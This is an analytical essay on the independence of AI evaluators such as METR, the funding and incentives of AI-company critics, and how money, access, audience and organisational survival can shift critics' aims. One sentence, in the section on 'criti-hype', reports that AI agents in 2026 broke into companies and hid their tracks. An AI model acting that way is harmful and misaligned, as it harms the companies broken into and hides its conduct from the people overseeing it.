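METR does not accept payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it model access and free tokens, the units in which companies charge for using a model (METR's *Featured Research*). Donors pay for the rest. METR said in its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) that each of its main areas of work, including its new risk assessments, could use about $5 million in 2026. It had received about $17 million in 2024 through the Audacious Project, which brings together large philanthropic donors. Transluce also takes no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, but OpenAI covers computing costs and provides equipment and a workspace.

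Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they examine or depend on it financially or operationally. METR appears to meet the financial test. The operational test is harder to meet, because an embedded evaluator needs the company's permission to do its work, however it is funded. The companies also choose their evaluators. The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion before selecting it as one of its four assessors. Goodfire reportedly turned OpenAI down, which counts in its favour, but it is unusual for a client to offer to buy its auditor.

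Gyges (2026) answers the question in his title, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, with a firm no. Writing in September, before the October terms were known, he argued that METR had too few staff, was too close to the company and had no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. METR had disclosed that some of its staff had strong social ties to AI company employees and that it worked from a research centre that also hosted some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic if it had to be as independent as the law requires financial auditors to be.

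The October terms address part of this criticism, because METR can now publish findings that Anthropic dislikes, and did so in November. They don't address the point about authority. Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect. A bank can't remove its examiners, because they are there by law. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have published the conditions under which it could end an evaluator's access, and no known law prevents either company from ending it.

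Expelling METR would still embarrass Anthropic, whose chief executive made a public promise that investors and legislators have heard. METR could also announce that it had lost its access. OpenAI can drop an evaluator more easily because its agreements are short. It can let a pilot end without offering a second contract, and outsiders would find it hard to tell whether the company was punishing a critical report or had learned what it wanted to know.

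Outsiders also have difficulty checking an evaluator's independence. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of secrecy for information, under a policy that covers the organisation's funding and its relationships with AI companies as well as technical material. Some of this secrecy is necessary, since no company would share its plans with an evaluator that leaked. But donors and readers may therefore have to take METR's word for some facts relevant to whether they should trust it.

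### What keeps critics going

Large philanthropic gifts pay for much of the organised criticism of AI companies. The Future of Life Institute received cryptocurrency worth about $665 million in 2021 from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum network. Musk had given it $10 million in 2015, and gifts like that help explain why OpenAI asked its critics about their funders. Small donations are less convenient to collect, but a group is less likely to lose them all at once. If 5,000 supporters each give $10 a month, the group receives $600,000 a year and can easily absorb the loss of any one of them. If the same amount came from a single foundation, the group might have to close if the foundation's board decided to stop funding it.

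Some of the most useful help doesn't involve a grant. Lawrence Lessig, a law professor at Harvard, represented the *Right to Warn* signatories without charge. This lowered K, the legal cost in the decision inequality. His reputation may also have reduced the chance of retaliation, because a company that sued a signatory would have faced a well-known opponent.

Other services help insiders before they decide to speak. AIWI's Third Opinion service lets employees ask independent experts questions without revealing confidential information. An engineer unsure whether a skipped test is dangerous can find out before risking anything. A non-profit called Psst stores insiders' information in an encrypted "safe" and looks for other people with similar concerns, much as Ayres and Unkovic proposed for their escrow. These services reduce doubt and isolation, which theory suggests keep many people quiet,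 but their results are hard to judge because successes often aren't publicly visible.

Legislators, unlike donors, can raise questions that a company may eventually be legally required to answer. Greg Casar and 19 other members of Congress did this when they wrote to Altman about the dismissed researchers, whose case had been a personal dispute until then. Sympathetic legislators also give campaigners a realistic goal, which probably keeps them more motivated than a general wish for AI companies to behave better would.

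Dissent is also easier to keep up when it is a paid job. Kokotajlo now runs a non-profit that publishes AI forecasts, so he can spend his working week on the subject that made him leave OpenAI. A former employee without such a job has to fit criticism around other work, and a new employer may not welcome it. Friends matter too, though nobody seems to have measured how much. The social ties that worry Gyges may also let a nervous employee ask an evaluator for advice over dinner. Without those ties, evaluators would look more independent but might know less.

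### Whether outside pressure works

Rob Wiblin hosts the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives careers advice. He calls the record of efforts by outsiders and objecting staff to hold AI companies to account "pretty remarkable for the modest amount of effort" behind it. He argues that this is partly because many people inside the companies want to do the right thing, so critics often have allies there. He also thinks this pressure will matter more as AI develops faster, because governments may not have time to pass laws.

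Anthropic's draft federal bill is the more recent. It would have let the government halt the training of a dangerous model only if the Commerce Secretary personally approved a detailed case and persuaded a single court in Washington that the danger was imminent and that nothing less restrictive would work. Each order would have expired after 45 days. States would have lost the power to require safety plans, independent evaluations or incident reports. When critics attacked the leaked draft, Anthropic's head of federal affairs published a long defence, and Amodei conceded that the company could have handled it better.

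Public criticism is the obvious explanation for Anthropic's promise to rewrite the part that overrides state laws, since the promise came only after the leak. But lobbyists often ask for more than they expect to get, so Anthropic may always have been ready to give up some of these terms. It also needed votes from lawmakers who might have rejected the same clauses without any campaign. By Wiblin's account, Anthropic was offering to let states set standards for evaluators and regulate emergency shutdown mechanisms, but the offer didn't address his main objection, that states couldn't halt training. He also accepts that Anthropic had an understandable reason to limit federal power, given the hostility it had faced from parts of the Trump administration.

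OpenAI's exit terms are stronger evidence. The company had used them since 2019, or for about 260 weeks, and abandoned most of them within days of Kelsey Piper's first report in May 2024. If the timing had been random, the chance of OpenAI dropping the terms that week would have been less than 0.5%. But Kwon said his team had noticed the problem a month earlier, which weakens this argument. If OpenAI was going to remove the terms within ten weeks of noticing the problem anyway, the chance of a coincidence rises to about 10%.

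Even so, the report probably made OpenAI act faster and go further, since the company also released people who had already signed. OpenAI gave up little by doing this, because it said it had never cancelled anyone's vested units. Current employees also had reason to be angry, since the terms would one day apply to them. And Piper needed leaked documents and Kokotajlo's refusal to sign before she could prove anything. Outside pressure succeeded here, but insiders supplied the evidence and perhaps much of the pressure.

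AIWI's campaign for companies to publish their whistleblowing policies had a more ambiguous result. Anthropic published its policy after the campaign began, but in the meantime California had passed SB 53, which requires internal reporting channels. According to Transformer, Koch welcomed Anthropic's decision as one made without direct pressure from regulators or a scandal. If he is right, the campaign may have contributed to the decision, or Anthropic may simply have thought publishing was a good idea.

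Two or three successes can't establish a track record without a count of the failures. The failures include Google keeping its military contract and Meta still preventing Sarah Wynn-Williams from promoting her book. If campaigners have made 50 serious attempts to change what AI companies do and succeeded five times, a list of the five would look impressive even though 90% of attempts had failed. But Wiblin's claim is about results relative to effort, so it could be true even if most attempts fail. If each attempt cost $100,000, each success would have cost $1 million, including the failed attempts. That is very little for a change in how a frontier AI company treats thousands of employees or tests a dangerous model.

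## How incentives can shift critics' aims

Counting a campaign's successes only makes sense if its aim stays the same. Suppose a campaigner demanded in 2023 that companies stop training larger models, and in 2026 she celebrates a law that only makes them publish safety plans. She may have concluded that a halt was unrealistic, or that the models were less dangerous than she had feared. Or the milder demand may have brought her grants and invitations, and she gradually stopped calling for a halt.

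### Telling drift from a change of mind

Outsiders can't read her mind, but they can compare four things.

| What to compare | Points to an honest change of mind | Points to drift |
|---|---|---|
| Stated aim | She says openly that it has changed | She uses the old words for a smaller demand |
| Later conduct | She acts on the new view even when that costs her something | She acts on it only when it pays |
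| Reasons | She cites evidence that would also persuade someone with nothing to gain | She gives no reason, or one she used to reject |
| Gain | She gained little, or gained it from people who didn't care which view she held | She gained from people who preferred the new view |

Each comparison is weak evidence on its own. Suppose 30% of critics who soften their demands have drifted, and the rest have honestly changed their minds. If 80% of the drifters gained money or standing from the change, but so did 50% of the others, learning that a critic gained raises the probability of drift from 30% to only 41%. Suppose also that 70% of the drifters can give no new reason for their change, compared with 20% of the others. If the critic who gained also can't give a new reason, the probability rises to 71%.

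A critic whose aims have shifted may still be right. Elon Musk runs a rival AI company and would benefit if his lawsuit damaged OpenAI, but whether OpenAI broke its founding promises depends on what it promised and what it did. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) describes how Google questioned research by the Campaign for Accountability because Oracle, another technology company, funded the group. Oracle's interest was a good reason to check the research, but the research could still have been correct. Motives matter most when readers can't check a claim for themselves, as with a redacted safety report.

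People who defend AI companies have incentives too. The same four comparisons apply to an employee with $5 million in shares who calls the critics alarmist, even if he is sincere, and to the companies themselves. OpenAI attributes its new willingness to work with state lawmakers to its own technology, but the change also gave it a say in their bills. How it responds to a bill it can't shape would be better evidence of its motives than either its explanation or the influence it gained.

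### Money

Campaign groups often can't support themselves on members' fees. Walker (1983) found that the creation and survival of American interest groups depended even more on money from outside the membership than on attracting and keeping members. A patron can use that dependence to change a group's aims. It can also change the balance of a movement by funding some groups more than others, even if no group changes its demands. Suppose five moderate and five radical groups each have $1 million a year, and a foundation gives each moderate group another $1 million. The moderates' share of the movement's money rises from 50% to 67%.

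The best-known test of whether funding changes a movement's aims comes from the US civil rights movement. Jenkins and Eckert (1986) compared newspaper records of protests with records of funding. According to *Organizational Issues* (2014), a set of university lecture notes on social movements, they found that outside money followed protest. Patrons favoured moderate organisations, especially after the mid-1960s, which steered the movement in a moderate direction. But patrons also gave some money to known militants, apparently to support rather than moderate them, and funding didn't seem to distract activists from the more militant "Black power" agenda. Funding fell after 1973, when disruption had already declined.

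Private funders can use their money to influence a group's decisions, which Francis calls "movement capture" in *The Price of Civil Rights* (2019). In 1916 the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP) began a major campaign against lynching. By 1925 it was badly short of money and had no large donor for that work. The Garland Fund, a foundation, then offered the largest donation the NAACP had ever received, on condition that it work on education. Francis read the NAACP's board minutes from 1911 to 1940 to see which subjects its leaders discussed, and argues that the grant was a principal cause of the organisation's shift in focus from racial violence to school segregation.

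The legal historian John Fabian Witt replies that the NAACP's leaders also quietly turned the fund's money towards an agenda they already had, according to Ernst's summary in *Francis and Witt on the NAACP and the Garland Fund* (2020). Both sides accept that the grant and the change of emphasis went together, but they disagree about the leaders' reasons. Sometimes a funder may have little to change because the group already shares its views. HistPhil's *Movement Capture and the Long Arc of the Black Freedom Struggle* (2020) cites the historian Karen Ferguson, who found that the Ford Foundation and the Congress of Racial Equality shared a moderate liberalism in the 1960s.

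The most detailed figures for AI concern academics. Abdalla and Abdalla counted the grants and awards that computer science professors at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Stanford, Berkeley and Toronto had received from 14 large technology companies, including OpenAI, at any point in their careers. They then counted all financial ties, adding jobs, internships and support during graduate study.

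| Professors whose funding or history was known | Direct funding | Any financial tie |
|---|---|---|
| All computer science | 77 of 149 (52%) | 125 of 148 (84%) |
| At least one paper on AI ethics since 2015 | 19 of 33 (58%) | 32 of 33 (97%) |

The 58% figure excludes 16 professors whose websites gave too little information. If none of them had received funding, the share would be 39%, and if all of them had, it would be 71%. It is also unclear whether companies sought out professors who study ethics, because the share was the same among all AI professors whose funding was known (48 of 83, or 58%).

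These figures show that many academics had ties to the industry, but not that the ties changed what they wrote. Abdalla and Abdalla say they can't prove that companies intend to influence academics, but argue that the incentives distort research even without such intent. They compare the industry with tobacco companies, whose research council boasted of spending more than $130 million on independent science. Most of that money went to work unrelated to the health effects of tobacco. A researcher could use such a grant to do honest work on the biology of cancer without ever reaching a conclusion that hurt cigarette sales.

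The equivalent in AI would be a field that studies how to make a model's errors fairer and seldom asks whether anyone should deploy the model. Abdalla and Abdalla think this has happened, but their figures don't test it. A better test would compare applicants who narrowly won a company grant with those who narrowly missed one, because the two groups should start with similar views. If the winners later criticised the company less, the money would be the likely reason.

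### Access

A company can also reward a critic by listening. Suppose a campaigner meets an AI company's policy staff 12 times a year and thinks each meeting has a 5% chance of changing something important. By that estimate, she has a 46% chance of at least one success over the year. A harsh article might have a 10% chance of success but would end the meetings, so she doesn't write it. If the true chance is only 0.5% per meeting, the meetings give her about a 6% chance, and she would do better to publish. She can't easily find out which figure is right, and the company has an incentive to let her believe the higher one.

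The Partnership on AI is an early case. Google, Microsoft, Facebook, IBM, Amazon and others founded it in 2016 to develop good practice, and invited universities and civil-society groups to join. Abdalla and Abdalla quote a complaint that none of the non-profit members had any power and that their membership "ends up serving a legitimating function". The human rights organisation Access Now later left, saying it had not found that the partnership changed the companies' attitudes or encouraged them to consult civil society systematically.

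Access Now's departure shows that a group with access can still leave and say why. It also shows how access could lead to milder criticism even if no group changes its views. If ten groups join and the four most dissatisfied leave, the company can truthfully say that it consults six independent organisations, all fairly content. A reporter who asks only current members would get a misleading picture.

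Sometimes access should make a critic milder. An evaluator who reads a company's internal records may discover that its safeguards are better than outsiders assumed. She could show that evidence changed her view by citing it, but confidentiality agreements may prevent that. Her conduct is then a better guide to whether she is still independent. When METR published its disagreement with Anthropic in November 2026, it risked annoying a company whose permission it needs. But Anthropic had already promised not to veto such findings, so the publication may owe as much to that promise as to METR's independence. A better test of whether access softens critics would be to give the same safety report to reviewers with and without continuing access, and compare how severely they judge it.

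### Audience

Critics who depend on followers instead of companies face a different pressure, because they can learn what their followers want from the likes and shares on each post. Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues tested this in *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, using 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 people. Half had tweeted about a bitter Supreme Court confirmation, and the other half about an airline that dragged a passenger off a plane. The researchers trained software to recognise moral outrage, then checked whether people expressed more of it after their outraged tweets had done well.

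Brady and colleagues found that when the feedback on a user's outraged tweets doubled, the user expressed only 2% to 3% more outrage on the next day they tweeted. They note that a person with a large following can get far more than double the usual response, and that small effects may add up over time. People who had been tweeting for longer reacted less to recent feedback, perhaps because they had already learned what worked. Two experiments with 240 people on a simulated version of Twitter also supported the idea that people learn to express outrage from feedback.

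Users also expressed more outrage when the people around them did, whatever their own politics. Users in ideologically extreme networks, where outrage was common, responded less to likes and shares. A critic in a close circle of angry colleagues may therefore be copying them more than trying to please an audience.

This is good evidence that audiences affect tone, but audience capture also means a change in what the speaker wants or claims to believe. A campaigner can sound angrier and make the same demand. Readers may also overestimate the anger. In *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks*, Brady, Luo and colleagues asked people how outraged they had felt when they posted a message. Readers consistently thought the posters had felt more outraged than they reported.

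Jacob Coxon's warning about human extinction drew far more attention than Zoë Hitzig's criticism of advertising. Other critics could conclude that warning about larger dangers attracts larger audiences. This doesn't show that Coxon chose his message to attract attention. The recent Hugging Face hack may explain the attention, and he reportedly gave up equity to resign. Showing audience capture would require a record of what a critic demanded before and after gaining followers, and the reasons they gave for any change.

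The historian of technology Lee Vinsel argues that attention can distort what critics say about technology. He coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that, as *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022) puts it, "both needs and feeds on hype". A critic who says a product will control everyone's mind repeats the seller's claim that it is extraordinarily powerful, adding only that this is bad. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024) gives the example of a US senator who worried that emotion-recognition systems would help governments pick out dissidents with great accuracy. If such systems don't work, the people in danger are those wrongly identified as dissidents, and a law written to prevent accurate detection might not help them.

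Vinsel also thinks attention affects which subjects academics choose. In a 2024 essay, summarised in Critical Studies of Education & Technology's *Start Where the Pain Is*, he complains that researchers who publicly denounce technology's harms often study fashionable inventions that hardly anyone uses yet. Journalists face the same temptation. Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All* admits that its technology desk is "often fond of" this kind of doom.

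Whether a warning is criti-hype depends on what the technology can do at the time. In 2022, a warning that AI agents would break into companies and hide their tracks might have looked like an advertisement for products that struggled to fill in a form. OpenAI's agents did both in 2026. Vinsel's argument is therefore most useful for asking critics which test result would show that the feared ability doesn't exist. A critic who can answer, and who changes the warning when that result comes in, is doing more than repeating the seller's claims. A warning can also be true even when the company has an interest in looking powerful.

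### Allies and tactics

Critics also change to keep allies and to win over a public that dislikes some forms of protest. *The activist's dilemma* (2020), by Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff, describes six experiments in which people (3,399 in total, according to Psyciencia) read about protests. Participants supported a movement less when its members blocked highways or vandalised property than when they protested moderately. The pattern held for animal rights, anti-abortion and anti-Trump movements. Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that even people who shared a movement's politics reacted this way.

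*The activist's dilemma* found that observers considered extreme protest actions immoral and felt less connected to the protesters, and so identified with them less. Activists don't seem to expect this. Of the 121 activists surveyed, 114 were at least somewhat willing to take extreme action, and they generally believed it would increase public support.

James Ozden objects that the experiments showed every participant a protest, whereas in real life a blockade gets more coverage than a march. In *Feinberg et al., 2020*, he argues that a larger audience can make up for a weaker effect on each viewer. Suppose a march reaches 100,000 people and wins over 2% of them, while a blockade reaches 2 million and wins over 0.5%. The march gains 2,000 supporters and the blockade gains 10,000. This holds only if the blockade wins over more viewers than it loses. If it loses a net 0.5%, the larger audience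 means the movement loses 10,000 supporters.

A blockade might still help other groups with the same cause. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) describes two experiments with 2,772 people. Participants first read about an animal rights or climate group, whose aims and tactics varied. They then read about a second, moderate group, whose description was always the same. In the animal rights experiment, the radical version of the first group doused meat trucks with blood, blocked offices and sometimes advocated violence.

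| Animal rights experiment: average support | First group moderate | First group radical | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| For the first group, by its tactics | 3.94 | 2.99 | −0.95 |
| For the first group, by its aims | 4.46 | 2.53 | −1.93 |
| For the second group, by the first group's tactics | 5.01 | 5.25 | +0.24 |

Radical tactics reduced support for the group that used them by about four times as much as they raised support for the other group. The gain was about 0.14 standard deviations, and was roughly the same in the climate experiment. Simpson and colleagues attribute it to contrast, since the other group's methods seemed milder by comparison. They warn that contrast was probably more likely because participants read about both groups in quick succession. Outside a laboratory, opponents can also persuade people that the two groups are the same.

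The middle row is the most relevant to drift in critics' aims. Radical aims reduced support for the first group twice as much as radical tactics did, so a group that wants to be popular gains more by demanding less than by no longer blocking roads. Giving up all animal products would change most participants' own lives, so a group that demands a ban on some kinds of AI research might lose less support.

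These findings suggest that a blockade of an AI company's offices would probably hurt Stop AI and might slightly help a group such as Encode, which lobbies for bills. It could also help Encode raise money. The sociologist Herbert Haines found that militancy by radicals increased funding for moderate civil rights organisations, according to *Organizational Issues*. Moderates therefore have a reason to stress that they are more reasonable than radicals, and may eventually avoid any demand that radicals also make.

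Working with moderates doesn't necessarily make a critic's aims more modest, though. Coxon signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026, but by November he was publicly demanding a ban on AI systems that improve themselves. Signing a modest letter is a sign that a critic's aims have shifted only if the critic then stops asking for what the letter left out.

### Organisational survival

Most campaigns that last turn into organisations with staff, offices and bills. In *Political Parties* (1911), the sociologist Robert Michels argued that a few leaders end up controlling any large organisation, however democratic it was at first. Members can't all decide everything, so they delegate, and the leaders gain skills and information that ordinary members lack. Those leaders then depend on the organisation for their income and standing, and preserving it can replace its original aim, a shift known as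 goal displacement.

Michels called his theory an iron law, but it has exceptions. *Union Democracy* (1956), by Lipset, Trow and Coleman, studies one, an American printers' union that remained unusually democratic. The March of Dimes complicates the theory in another way. It began in 1938 as a foundation to fight polio and helped pay for Jonas Salk's vaccine. The sociologist David Sills studied it in the 1950s, when the vaccine was about to remove its purpose. The foundation stayed open and shifted its work to birth defects in 1958 and later to premature birth.

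An organisation can gain from changing its aim and still have good reasons to do so. A cynic could say that this one was looking for a disease to keep its staff employed. But it had achieved its first aim and it announced the new one openly, which isn't how goal displacement usually happens. It also had a network of volunteers and donors that would have taken years to rebuild.

An AI evaluator could face the harder version of this problem, because its task is unfinished. In its first year, a hypothetical evaluator with five staff turns down any contract that lets the company edit its findings. Five years later it has 40 staff, who cost $10 million a year, and the next company insists on editing. If the evaluator refuses, it will have to lay people off. The director may decide that weak access is better than none, and she may be right. The four evaluators that accepted OpenAI's restrictive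 terms in November 2026 may have settled for too little, or they may have taken a first step towards better access. Whether they demand more when their contracts end will be good evidence of which they did.

A group that closes down to avoid drifting from its aims can no longer achieve anything. *Organizational Issues* summarises studies that differ on whether formal organisation helps or weakens protest movements. Frances Fox Piven and Richard Cloward argued in 1977 that organisations tame movements and so weaken them. Suzanne Staggenborg found that paid staff helped abortion-rights groups survive hard times, though the groups also moved towards more conventional tactics. After years of debate, scholars broadly concluded that organisations do tame movements but sometimes help people win.

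### Critics who join or found AI companies

The largest rewards go to critics who build the technology themselves. OpenAI's founders set it up as a non-profit in 2015 because they worried about who would control powerful AI. In 2019 OpenAI created a profit-making arm, saying it needed far more money than donors would give. Dario Amodei and others left to found Anthropic in 2021. They argued, much as OpenAI's founders had, that somebody would build advanced AI anyway, so it was better for careful people to do it. A company with the best models can also study their dangers directly, show rivals that precautions are affordable, and influence the law.

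Anyone who distrusts the existing companies can use this argument to start another, though at most one founder can be right that theirs is the most careful. Each new company also adds to the competition that all of them say they fear. Critics of Anthropic therefore charge that it attracted investment and pushed rivals to release models sooner, which sped up the race it was supposed to make safer.

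The charge that Anthropic makes a catastrophe more likely could be true even if the company is more careful than its rivals. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe would have been 10% without Anthropic. If its precautions and influence lower that chance by two percentage points and the faster race it causes adds one, the risk falls to 9%. If the faster race adds three points instead, the risk rises to 11%. Nobody has measured either effect, and the company's employees have a financial reason to believe the more flattering figures.

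Several kinds of evidence would narrow the disagreement:

- whether investors in Anthropic would otherwise have kept their money out of AI or given it to a rival;
- rivals' internal messages about release dates, before and after each of Anthropic's launches;
- whether rivals copied its safety practices before any law made them;
- how often it gave up revenue for safety when its rivals did not.

Anthropic has offered some evidence of the last kind. It says it had an early version of Claude in 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and chose not to release it, which gave up a possible lead. But Anthropic made that choice before it had many customers or a share price to protect, so it is weaker evidence of how the company would choose today. The rivals' messages would be the most valuable evidence but are the hardest to get. Abdalla and Abdalla note that the tobacco companies' reasons for funding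 research stayed hidden until litigation uncovered them in 1998.

Anthropic's draft federal bill is a good case for applying the four comparisons. The company says it wants regulation that reduces the risks of AI. Amodei has put the chance that AI goes "really, really badly" at 25% and wrote in September that AI's improvement of itself "must be pursued very carefully, if at all". Yet the draft restricted governments' power to halt training, and Anthropic stood to gain from that restriction.

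Anthropic's distrust of the Trump administration may explain the limits on federal power. But Wiblin points out that letting state attorneys general bring cases to the same court would have avoided relying on a single federal official. A company worried only about a hostile administration should have liked that option. Anthropic's conduct therefore fits a drift in its aims somewhat better than it fits its stated aim, though its lobbyists may not have thought of the alternative. How Anthropic rewrites the bill will be better evidence.

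The effect of incentives on individual employees is harder to judge. William Saunders and Daniel Ziegler presumably gained good salaries and perhaps shares when they joined Anthropic after signing *Right to Warn*. But Anthropic has renounced the kind of gag clause the letter opposed, so joining it doesn't conflict with what they had asked for. If they later defended a gag clause there, that would suggest their aims had shifted.

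### Safeguards and what they cost

A critic can make shifts in her aims easier to notice by publishing them before anyone offers her money. "Make AI safe" is too vague, because almost any later position fits it. "No company should train a model that can improve itself until an outside body has approved the safety tests" is specific enough to compare with what she says in three years. A specific aim is also harder to change. If she learns that the tests don't work and changes her demand, opponents will call her inconsistent, so she should also publish the reason for each change.

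When critics disclose their funding and investments, readers can better judge how much checking a claim needs. For former employees this includes shares, since someone with $3 million in an AI company may lose money if a strict law passes. Disclosure can also help a critic who attacks a company whose shares she still holds, because readers can see that she is speaking against her own financial interest. But donors may want to stay anonymous, particularly after OpenAI's subpoenas, and a group that names every donor may attract fewer.

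Abdalla and Abdalla think disclosure only makes people aware that a problem exists. They favour cutting, or at least severely reducing, financial ties between academics and the industry. Applied strictly to past ties, that rule would exclude 32 of the 33 professors in their sample who had written on AI ethics and whose histories were known. They also propose a law that gives unaffiliated academics access to companies' systems, which would remove one reason for having ties.

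Having several donors protects a group only if they wouldn't all leave together. If four foundations each provided a quarter of the budget but all got their money from AI shares, a fall in the market could remove the whole budget, and a campaign that threatened those shares might offend all four. Finding donors who disagree with each other takes more staff time, and each may want a different report.

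A group could expose some of the effects of audience and hype by publishing a list of its predictions, noting which had failed and explaining what it had changed. If it published 40 predictions and got 10 wrong, opponents would quote the 10, while a group that never made a checkable prediction would escape criticism. Funders could correct this by asking every group they support to keep such a list.

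Conditions for leaving matter most to people inside companies, whose standards can slip gradually. Suppose a researcher joins because she thinks her work adds at most a 1% chance of disaster, which she considers acceptable. If the risk she accepts grows by 20% each year, it will reach about 2% after four years without her ever noticing a large change. If she wrote down on her first day what would make her resign, she could later see how far she had moved.

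Such a condition can fail if she chooses a bad one and leaves over something harmless, which would remove a critic from the company for no benefit. The wording may also leave too much room for interpretation. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a careful rival that came close to building human-level AI first, and to help it instead. But OpenAI decides whether a rival is careful enough and close enough. The researcher would have the same problem if she alone judged whether her employer had crossed her line, with several million dollars of shares at stake. She could ask a friend who owns no shares to judge instead, but her contract may forbid her to tell the friend what the company has done.
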